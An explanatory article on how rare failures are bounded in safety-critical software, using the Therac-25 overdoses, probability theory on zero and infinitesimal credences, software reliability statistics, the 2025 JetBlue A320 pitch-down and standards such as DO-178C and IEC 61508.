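# Can failure have zero probability? How rare failures are bounded in safety-critical software and machine learning

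## What does it mean to call a failure impossible?

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how to know this before they do. Its practitioners work with very small probabilities because they assess systems such as aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems and medical machines, where a single failure may kill. They ask whether the probability of a failure can ever be exactly zero and, if it is merely tiny, how likely a failure becomes over millions of runs. The same questions now arise for machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

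The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows why it matters what people mean when they call a failure impossible. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought it to market in late 1982. The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays required an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and this beam had to pass through a target and a filter on a rotating turntable. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the raw beam could hit the patient. The older Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

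*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a fault tree that AECL drew up for the Therac-25 in March 1983. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the basic events that could cause it and gives each event a probability. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or four in a billion. Its report did not justify either number. AECL also assumed that testing had reduced the programming errors and left out any that remained, so the fault tree apparently included only computer failures caused by broken hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It is also unclear whether the probabilities are per treatment, per hour, or over the machine's whole life.

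Eleven clinics installed the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six patients. A normal single dose is about 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement |
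| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications |

The doses are reconstructions, and results varied enormously when different clinics simulated the malfunctions. Nobody disputes the scale.

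AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not fail in the ways they suspected. After the first accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers answered that it could not. After the second, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a faulty switch. It modified the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. When Yakima reported its first injury, AECL replied on 24 February 1986 that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", and added two pages of technical reasons. Leveson and Turner quote a report in which the Yakima physicist says that, given an improvement of five orders of magnitude, nobody there believed the machine had malfunctioned. At Tyler, an AECL engineer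 reportedly said that an overdose was not possible. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, remarks that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. That suggests something like one overdose in 10,000 to 100,000 treatments. If the 1983 figure of 10⁻¹¹ was meant per treatment, it was too low by a factor of a million or more. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, describes a later fault tree in which AECL used a much higher figure, a general failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software events, based on the machine's record. Leveson and Turner doubted that figure too, because it treated every kind of software error as equally likely.

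In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson wrote that in every software accident she had investigated or read up on over thirty years, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. Accident investigators don't see the assessments that turned out fine, so we can't tell from this how often such assessments mislead. But it does show that people read a very small probability as "cannot happen."

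### Three things "zero risk" can mean

Sometimes the claim is that a failure is *logically impossible*, meaning that it would contradict the way the system works or the assumptions made about it. A one-byte counter, for example, cannot hold the number 256, because the largest number eight bits can represent is 255. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true. The Therac-20 contained the same programming defect that killed the Tyler patients, but its protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. An overdose of that kind was impossible as long as the circuits worked, but could have happened if they broke.

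An event with *probability zero* is not necessarily impossible. Suppose a pointer spins and stops at a random angle, with every angle equally likely. The probability that it stops at exactly 90 degrees is zero. The same is true of every other angle, but the pointer always stops at one of them.

The third meaning is *small enough to ignore*. This is a decision about what to do, and people can make it while still believing that the failure could happen. It depends on the stakes and on how often the system will run. Aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

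Even if justified, AECL's fault-tree numbers could have supported only a claim of this last kind, but in its letter to Yakima, AECL claimed logical impossibility.

### Faults, failures and how to count them

The second Yakima accident illustrates the most basic distinction. While the machine was being set up, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a one-byte counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero, so it skipped the check on every 256th pass, when the counter rolled over to zero. On 17 January 1987 the operator pressed the "set" button at just that moment, with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light, and the beam came on at full energy.

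The counter was a *fault*, a defect in a program or design that makes it behave wrongly on at least one input. The overdose was a *failure*, an event in which the running system does not do what its users require. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until it produces an incorrect state inside the system. Standards use these words inconsistently, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, so it helps to check what a safety report means by "error" or "fault".

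Failures can be counted per demand or per unit of operation. A *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a request to shut down a reactor. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from its real use. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to meet a pfd of 10⁻³, which allows an average of one failure per thousand demands. For a system that works continuously, the more natural measure is the *failure rate*, which is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of operation. A flight-control computer that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Whether software can have a failure rate at all is disputed. Multiplying the pfd by the number of demands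 per year gives the expected number of failures per year, so a shutdown system with a pfd of 10⁻³ that faces two demands a year will fail about 0.002 times a year.

Both measures depend on the system's *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs it meets in real use, which varies with who uses it and how. The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to train students. Its fuses and breakers might trip three times a week while a new class was learning the controls, and then not trip for months. New students made many different kinds of mistakes and found inventive ways of editing the treatment settings, and the centre's physicist worked out that certain editing sequences set off the same fault as at Tyler. The pfd changed between these periods because the operational profile changed, even though the program was the same.

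Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the relation as a formula for a program that always responds to the same demand in the same way. Write P(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands. In words: add up the probabilities of the demands on which the program fails. Suppose that one treatment in 2,000 involves an edit quick enough to set off the Tyler fault, and that nothing else goes wrong. The pfd is then 1/2,000, or 0.0005.

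The sum is exactly zero either because the program has no fault of the relevant kind, so that F(x) is 0 everywhere, or because the demands that trigger its faults never occur in real use. In the second case, the sum is guaranteed to stay zero only while the profile stays the same.

The formula also shows why a deterministic program can have a probability of failure. Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that software does not wear out, and that a fault always causes a failure when circumstances activate it. Those circumstances occur with some probability, so the program's failures occur with that probability too.

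### Chance, credence and confidence

Rushby uses a coin to separate two kinds of uncertainty. However well we know the coin, we cannot predict the next toss. The probability of heads is a property of the tossing, and this kind of probability, which includes a program's pfd, is called a *chance*. We may also be unsure whether the coin is fair, and more tosses will reduce that doubt. A person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, is a *credence*. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure that a shutdown system's pfd is below 10⁻³ has a credence of 0.9 in a statement about a chance. Another month of tests without a failure may raise that credence without changing the system.

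A *confidence bound* is a limit computed from data by a method that errs at most a stated fraction of the time. If a system handles 3,000 independent demands from its real operational profile without a failure, the 95 per cent confidence bound on its pfd is about 0.001. The 95 per cent describes the method, which would set the limit too low in at most 5 per cent of many uses. It is not a credence of 0.95 that this particular system's pfd is below the limit, because a credence also depends on what the engineer believed before the test.

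AECL's 10⁻¹¹ was hardly an estimate of a chance, since the analysis left out the faults that could produce the failure. It was not based on data that could have given a confidence bound. Read charitably, it was somebody's credence, stated without reasons. By contrast, after the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the repaired machine, Edward Miller, an official there, wrote that the agency could not say "with absolute certainty" that all the dangerous software problems had been found and eliminated, but that it was confident the new hardware and software safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences. The agency had only modest credence that the faults were gone, but the safeguards gave it high credence that the worst failures would be prevented.

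### What 10⁻⁹ per hour looks like

It is hard to see how much failure rates differ when they are written as exponents. Each step, such as from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, makes a failure ten times rarer. A machine that runs continuously with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour fails about once every fourteen months. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the average time between failures is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. At 10⁻¹¹, it is more than eleven million years. These are averages, so the first failure could still happen on the first day.

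These figures are also averages for a single machine. A thousand machines running continuously, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would together produce a failure about every 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years at about 0.1, which implies around 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year. No one would call a one-in-ten chance impossible, even though the failure rate of each aircraft is the same as before.

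### The two claims

Engineers often hear two claims together that rest on this kind of arithmetic. The first is that no failure has a probability of exactly zero. Leveson and Turner come close to this claim when they write that "there is always another software bug". The second is that anything run often enough will therefore fail.

The meaning of the first claim depends on which kind of probability it is about. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write of "the inevitability of uncertainty", meaning that one can rarely assert a claim about safety or reliability with certainty. That is a point about credence, and the Therac-25 supports it. It does not imply that every program has a pfd above zero. If a program contains no fault that its users will ever trigger, its pfd is zero, whether or not anyone can know it.

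The conclusion of the second claim follows only if the chance of failure is above zero, and an engineer's doubt does not make it so. The repetitions must also include new demands or conditions, some of which cause the program to fail. A deterministic program that handles a demand correctly will handle the same demand correctly every time if it starts from the same state on working hardware, so repeating that demand adds no risk.

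## Can a probability rightly be exactly zero?

The usual argument that no failure has zero probability starts from *Cromwell's rule*, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice about degrees of belief. The rule is never to give an event probability 1 unless logic can show it is true, or probability 0 unless logic can show it is false. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to a letter of 1650. Oliver Cromwell wanted the Church of Scotland to stop supporting the future Charles II, and asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

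The case for the rule rests on *Bayes' theorem*, the formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)],

where P(H | E) is the credence in H after learning E. If P(H) is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the answer, however well H explains the evidence. (If the bottom is zero too, the formula gives 0/0, which is no answer at all.)

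A hypothetical engineer at AECL thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the Therac-25 can burn a patient. A clinic then reports an injury that is 500 times more likely if the machine can do this than if it cannot. Her probability should rise to about a third, and a second report of the same strength should raise it to 99.6 per cent. A colleague who started at exactly zero would stay there even after a hundred such reports. These numbers are invented, but AECL's letters to its customers read much as if the company had started at zero.

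Writing credences as *log-odds* also shows this. The odds of H are P(H) divided by P(not H), and each piece of evidence multiplies them by how many times more likely that evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. On a decibel scale, where each factor of ten adds 10, the engineer starts at about −30, each report adds 27, and she ends at about +24. A credence of one half is 0 on this scale, and a credence of zero is minus infinity, which no finite sum can reach. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that nobody who starts with some doubt can lose all of it through a finite number of observations of finite strength.

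A program with a pfd of exactly zero never fails in use, so if the engineer is certain she saw it fail even once, her credence that its pfd is zero drops to zero. No number of successes can raise that credence to one.

The numbers 0 and 1 are probabilities, even though they become infinite on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are only another way of writing the same numbers, and ordinary probability theory needs both 0 and 1. The probabilities of rain and of no rain have to add up to 1, and the probability that a whole number is both even and odd has to be 0.

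People also disagree about whether Cromwell's rule should cover logic itself. Lindley exempted whatever logic can prove, but Arbital notes that some would extend the rule to logical facts. For example, someone who has just multiplied two ten-digit numbers by hand shouldn't be certain of the result, because she may have made a mistake. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so anyone with a lower credence breaks them. But those laws describe an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once, while Cromwell's rule is advice for people, who don't.

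The exemption matters for software because "this program gives the right answer on every input" is a mathematical statement once the meaning of the programming language and the program's intended behavior are specified. If the statement is true, it may be provable, in which case Lindley's rule allows a credence of 1. An engineer who has not seen the proof, or is unsure she followed it, should keep her credence below 1, and even a machine-checked proof leaves her some reason for doubt.

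### Should every possible event get a positive probability?

Philosophers have generalized Cromwell's rule into the principle of *regularity*. A probability function is *regular* if it gives every possible event a probability above zero, and the principle requires rational credences to be regular. Some philosophers require chances to be regular too.

The plausibility of regularity depends on what "possible" means. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) deliberately leaves this open, and Tang shows in *Regularity Reformulated* that each interpretation causes problems. If "possible" means logically possible, regularity forbids people to be certain that they exist. If it means compatible with what a person believes, then anyone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE may be completely certain of it, which conflicts with Cromwell's plea to accept that one's beliefs may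 be mistaken.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects all the main defences of regularity. The most familiar is that someone who starts at probability zero will stay there whatever the evidence. Another is that nobody could update on learning something that had probability zero, because the usual definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), would then divide by zero. Easwaran replies that this definition is optional. Karl Popper and others took conditional probability as basic, so that P(A | B) has a value even when P(B) is zero. Learning B can then raise the probability of A from zero to any value.

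Zero credence in a possible event can also be defended against an objection about betting. Someone whose credence in A is zero should apparently think it fair to give away a ticket that pays its holder a dollar if A happens. If A is possible, this looks irrational, because she might lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Easwaran answers that she can consider more than expected value. Giving the ticket away and receiving it both have an expected value of zero, but she can refuse to give it away because the giver can only lose.

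He says much the same about the simplest defence, that a possible event is more likely than a contradiction and so should have a higher probability. A person's credence is only part of her state of mind, which also includes the possibilities she has ruled out. She can give two events credence zero while having ruled out only one of them.

These replies work, but they don't help an engineer whose credence starts at zero on an ordinary question. Popper's method lets a credence rise from zero only when the evidence itself had probability zero. An injury report from a clinic has a probability above zero, so by Bayes' theorem her credence would stay at zero after she read it.

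### Where zero is hard to avoid

The pointer that may stop at exactly 90 degrees is already a problem for regularity. Easwaran uses the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. If the board is square, the dart has probability 1/n of landing in a strip around the board's vertical midline that is one n-th as wide as the board. The probability that it hits the midline itself is therefore at most 1/n. Since this holds for every n, no positive real number is small enough to be that probability. The same argument applies to the exact value of a physical constant, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Measurements leave a range of values open, and that range can be divided into any number of roughly equally likely intervals.

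Nearly all the points on a line must have probability zero, even if the probabilities are uneven. Fewer than n outcomes can each have a probability above 1/n, because n of them would total more than 1. We could therefore list every outcome with a positive probability by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the points on a line are too numerous to include even in an infinite list.

Defenders of regularity, among them David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, turned to *infinitesimals*, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. The extended system is called the *hyperreals*. The dart could then have an infinitesimal probability of hitting the line.

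Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this fails for a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Parker (2018) goes through the argument in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. For A to happen, the first toss must land heads and B must happen. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½ P(B). But B is the same kind of event as A, starting one second later, so P(A) = P(B). Therefore P(A) = ½ P(A), and the only solution is zero, in both the real numbers and the hyperreals.

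Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, objects that A and B are different kinds of event. A contains a single infinite sequence, while B contains two, because the first toss may be a head or a tail. Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical processes, regardless of which sets represent them. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and chances depend only on those laws and on local conditions, then starting a second earlier cannot make an endless run of heads less likely.

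Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, who had developed a theory of regular probabilities, raised a different objection in 2018. They argued that A and B get equal probabilities only when assessed in two separate models, one that counts from the first toss and one that counts from the second, and that Williamson had confused the two. Parker replies that the physical argument applies within any single accurate model. Howson returned to the dispute in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019).

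The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Howson accepts that, with infinitesimals, shifting a whole pattern of tosses by one toss can change its probability. He sees infinitesimals mainly as an aid to calculation, so this doesn't bother him much, but it should concern anyone who thinks they describe a coin's real chances.

Parker gives another example that does not need endless tossing. It starts with a point on a circle, adds a second point one radian further round, and continues forever. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no point comes up twice. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves every point to the place of the next, which gives the original set without its starting point. If a random spin favours no direction, it is equally likely to land in either set, so the starting point has probability zero. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, an earlier paper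 by Parker, makes the same argument with the spokes of a dartboard. A defender of regularity can still deny that a perfectly even spin is possible, and Parker admits that no known physical principle guarantees one.

Benci and colleagues also described, in order to refute it, an argument that each ticket in an infinite lottery has probability zero. If each ticket has probability p, removing one should raise the probability of each of the others to p/(1 − p). But the urn looks the same as before, so p = p/(1 − p), which makes p zero. Parker is less sure of his own side here, since removing a ticket need not raise the chance of any other particular ticket.

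Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues that some sets of options are too large for every option to have a probability above zero. Suppose that mutually exclusive options are placed in order and each has a positive probability. For each option, consider the set of all the options before it. Each step along the order adds an option of positive probability to this set, so no two of these sets have the same probability. There must therefore be at least as many probability values as options. But for any number system, some set of options has more members than the system has values. Pruss's example is the number of things that exist, which could be any of the infinities, however large. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (Pruss, 2013) gives a stronger version of the proof. Someone who holds that every option has a positive probability could choose a larger number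 system for each larger set of options, but then no single scale of probability would work for every question.

Pruss (2014) also found that something like regular probabilities for all events would imply the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is divided into pieces that are reassembled into two balls of the original size. It follows that some events have no well-defined probability. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek counts giving a possibility no probability at all as another way to violate regularity. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, he also argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational choice, which is awkward for the betting defence because it appeals to rational choice.

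There is also no way to calculate which infinitesimal probability an endless run of heads should have. The hyperreals include infinitely large whole numbers, and Easwaran imagines the tossing continuing up to one of them, N. A run of N heads has the infinitesimal probability 1/2ᴺ. That run includes the ordinary endless run, so the endless run must be at least as likely. But for any infinitesimal, one can pick an N that makes 1/2ᴺ larger. The probability of the endless run would therefore have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no hyperreal number is both.

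An engineer does not need to settle this philosophical dispute. An infinitesimal multiplied by any finite number of demands is still smaller than every positive real number, so a machine with an infinitesimal pfd would have no appreciable chance of failing in a billion years. A digital program with inputs of limited length also has only finitely many possible inputs, and one can give each a positive probability without raising these puzzles. Even under such a regular distribution, a program that is correct on every input has zero probability of failure, because no possible demand makes it fail.

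### From doubt to chance

Engineers may be right never to be certain that a program is free of faults, but it doesn't follow that its chance of failure must be above zero, as they sometimes conclude.

Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.9 that a program's pfd is exactly zero, and a credence of 0.1 that it is 10⁻⁴. She is obeying Cromwell's rule, since she is not certain either way. Her credence that the program will fail on the next demand is

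0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ is above zero, and it is the right number to use if she has to bet on the next demand. But it is an average over two possibilities, not the program's pfd. She believes the pfd is either zero or 10⁻⁴, and probably zero. Her 0.9 is a *probability of perfection*, which also limits how much risk can build up over a system's lifetime.

The mistake is easy to make because "it might fail" can mean either that the speaker has not ruled failure out or that some demand would make the program fail. A cautious engineer can truthfully say it of a correct program in the first sense, but not in the second.

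AECL made the opposite mistake. A program's pfd may well be zero, but that does not entitle anyone to be certain that it is. Lewis held that credences should follow *known* chances. If the engineer knew that the pfd was zero, her credence in a failure should be zero. Until she knows this, she has to allow for the possibility that the pfd is above zero.

### A program tested on every input

For a small enough program, an engineer can check every case. For example, a comparator in a shutdown system reads a temperature as a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535, and returns "trip" if the number is 40,000 or more and "stay on" otherwise. It stores no earlier readings, so its output depends only on the current one, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible inputs. At a thousand tests a second, testing them all takes about a minute.

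If every answer is right, the pfd is exactly zero, whatever the operational profile. This is much stronger than a confidence bound from random testing. If the tester had drawn 65,536 inputs at random, each equally likely, she would have missed about 24,000 of the possible inputs, because random draws repeat.

Testing every possible input soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. At 1,000 tests per second, testing every combination of two 16-bit readings takes about 50 days, and three readings take almost 9,000 years. Such testing can also miss failures that depend on values the program has stored. The Therac-25's position check could have passed a test at every turntable position, because the program skipped the check only when a stored counter was zero.

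The engineer should not be certain even about the comparator. The *specification*, the statement of what the program should do, may be wrong. If the reactor needs to shut down at 38,000, the comparator meets its specification but gives the wrong answer on 2,000 inputs. She may also doubt the *test oracle*, the tester's means of deciding whether an answer is right. If the oracle is a second program, and both programs wrongly treat a reading of exactly 40,000 as safe, they will agree on all 65,536 inputs. The test loop may also have stopped at 65,534, leaving the last input untested.

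These are all reasons for a credence below 1, but none of them gives the comparator a small positive chance of failure the way a coin has a chance of landing heads. If the specification, the oracle and the loop are all correct, the program's pfd is zero. If any of them is wrong, the pfd depends on how often the affected readings occur in use.

Unlike a correct program, the hardware that runs it has a chance above zero of failing on each demand. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, or a worn circuit can misread a voltage, so that the correct program returns a wrong answer. This chance is a property of the whole device, and running the 65,536 tests again would not remove it.

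## Does a program have a probability of failure at all?

Many practising engineers accept that hardware fails at random but deny that a program can have a probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022) make the fullest case for this view in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that mechanical parts corrode, crack and differ slightly from the moment they are made, so engineers can study many of them and predict how often such parts will break. Software doesn't physically degrade. Given the same input and state, a program always does the same thing, and any fault it has was there from the start. They conclude that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0, though they admit that this answer tends not to satisfy mechanical engineers who ask for a number.

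Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, question the same argument. The argument is that software execution is deterministic and therefore not *stochastic*, or random, so the mathematics of random processes cannot describe it and we can learn nothing about its failures from statistics. They reply that deterministic does not mean predictable. A shuffled pack of cards is in a fixed order, but a player who hasn't looked can still usefully reason about it with probabilities.

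The answer "1 or 0" also leaves out how often a program fails, which an operator needs to know. Two programs with one fault each would both score 0, even if one fails every minute and the other once a century.

### Where the chance comes from

In a 2015 argument on a system safety mailing list, Nick Tudor accepted that a program's environment is almost certainly random, but insisted that the software is not and so has no "reliability". In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) proposed speaking instead of "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair". This was a concession, because it means that nobody can determine a probability of failure on demand (pfd) from the code alone.

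The pfd of the comparator that trips at 40,000 when it should trip at 38,000 depends heavily on its environment. If all 65,536 possible readings were equally likely, its 2,000 wrong answers would make the pfd about 3 per cent. In a plant where one reading in a million falls between 38,000 and 39,999, the pfd is 10⁻⁶. In a hotter plant where one reading in 500 does, the same code has a pfd of 0.002, which is 2,000 times higher.

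Hardware failure rates also depend on the environment, since a bearing wears out sooner under a heavier load. But a slightly heavier load usually shortens the bearing's life only slightly, whereas a slight change in a program's inputs can take it from never failing to failing every time.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe the usual statistical model. Suppose that each demand comes independently from the same operational profile, and that the program always starts from the same state. Its successes and failures then form a *Bernoulli process*, like the tosses of a biased coin. If the pfd is p, the probability that the first failure comes on demand number k is

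(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p,

and the average wait for it is 1/p demands. The process has no memory. With a pfd of 0.002 the average wait is 500 demands, and after 499 successes it is still 500. So the model does not treat software as something that wears out. For systems that run continuously, engineers use the equivalent in continuous time, a *Poisson process* with a constant failure rate.

Independence is a strong assumption, because temperatures taken a second apart are not independent and the comparator's wrong answers would come in runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, defend the model for reactor protection systems, where one demand may come a year after the previous one and is unlikely to depend on it.

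Ignorance also makes deterministic behaviour look random. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) recalls that computer operators in the 1970s and 1980s could not predict whether a particular reboot would hang, but knew that about one in ten, or one in six, would. When the proportion changed, they suspected the hardware. An assessor usually doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong either, but that uncertainty affects her credence about the pfd, not the pfd itself.

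Timing can introduce chance within the computer itself. On a multicore processor, the time a calculation takes may depend on what the other cores are doing, and a late answer can be a failure. Ian Broster, who ran a company that analyses software timing, described a European project called PROXIMA that deliberately makes low-level timing random. Engineers can then calculate the probability of a missed deadline, which he said could be well below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Kästner (2015), replying in the same thread, preferred to choose predictable hardware and prove an upper limit on the running time.

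### The Airbus A320 and the flipped bit

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

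Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the company traced the weakness to one model of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the airframe. The European regulator ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. For most aircraft, this meant going back to the previous software, L103+. Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, of which fewer than 100 still needed the change on 1 December.

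However, the Sun was quiet on the day of the incident. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called the word "intense" "somewhat puzzling" because the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude. Nearly two weeks later, on 11 November, radiation at cruising height reached almost ten times its normal level. In *Single Event Upset*, Belgium's SIDC considers it more plausible that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system flipped a bit in the computer. SIDC also reports that Airbus tested various explanations on a simulator and ruled out all but radiation.

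An argument by elimination is reliable only if it considers every plausible alternative, and in its preliminary account the NTSB called the ELAC's software design only a possible contributing factor. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports a lawsuit in which passengers blame a recurring glitch during ELAC switchovers and allege that JetBlue knew about it. The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026.

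*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), by one of the two critics of software statistics, explains why reinstalling old software could fix a radiation problem. Airliners typically use memory that corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect the processor's own registers and cache. Designers therefore have several computers do the same calculation and compare the results, and software can add further protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team stored three copies of each critical value, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects, though he says this is a guess, that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little of this software protection.

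If he is right, particles hit the computer equally often under either version of the software, but more of the hits could move the elevator under L104. The formula for the pfd can cover this if x stands for the state of the hardware as well as the input. P(x) then includes the chance of a flipped bit, and F(x) is 1 for the flips that the program fails to catch. A better program on the same chip can therefore have a lower pfd.

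An earlier accident shows more plainly how a fixed fault can have a failure rate. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down violently, injuring more than a hundred people. One of its sensor units had sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control software failed to reject two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart and reacted as if the aircraft were stalling. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) cites an Australian government report that found no other case in more than 28 million hours of flying with that software. The software had the same weakness throughout those hours and failed once, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though a single event gives only a rough estimate.

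### How the standards divide

Airborne software does not need a failure rate to be approved. Under DO-178C, the main standard for it, developers assign each program a level based on how severe its failure would be, and higher levels have stricter requirements for design, review and testing. The committee that wrote the standard warned that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, such as how quickly defects are found, because the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed".

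IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, sets probabilistic targets at four *safety integrity levels*. At level 3, for example, a system that acts on demand must have a pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Oddly, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, the standard sets this target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of it. Instead, it recommends development methods. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated to an assessor that the software meets its share. So the two standards are closer in practice than their wording suggests.

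Annex D of the standard's seventh part, which is advice rather than a requirement, describes the statistical route for software that already has a history of use. A table lists the number of failure-free demands, or hours, needed for each level, such as 46,000 demands for level 3 at 99 per cent confidence. That many would support a bound of 10⁻⁴, the strict end of the level's range, and Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires only 4,600 for a bound of 10⁻³. Littlewood and Strigini also object that the standard's table gives two-sided intervals, although no user needs to be confident that a system fails at least as often as some lower limit.

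### The quarrel over Annex D

Ladkin and Littlewood report that, according to assessors they know, many developers want to just "put in the numbers" from their records and read off a level. This generally won't work. In their example, a client has logged about 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at level 3. A "run" of the system lasts from start-up to shutdown, so everything it receives in between, including the relative timing, counts as a single input. Few such inputs will ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how the client could show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones.

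Before anyone applies the mathematics, they want evidence that:

- the program is deterministic, and nothing left in its memory from earlier demands affects the result
- the probability of failure stays constant over time
- the records include every failure, even those that other failures masked
- future inputs will have the same distribution as the recorded ones
- no unnoticed feature of the environment affects the outcome.

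The first condition still allows a protection system to store a series of temperatures to measure how fast they are rising, provided that it resets before the next demand. The whole series then counts as one input.

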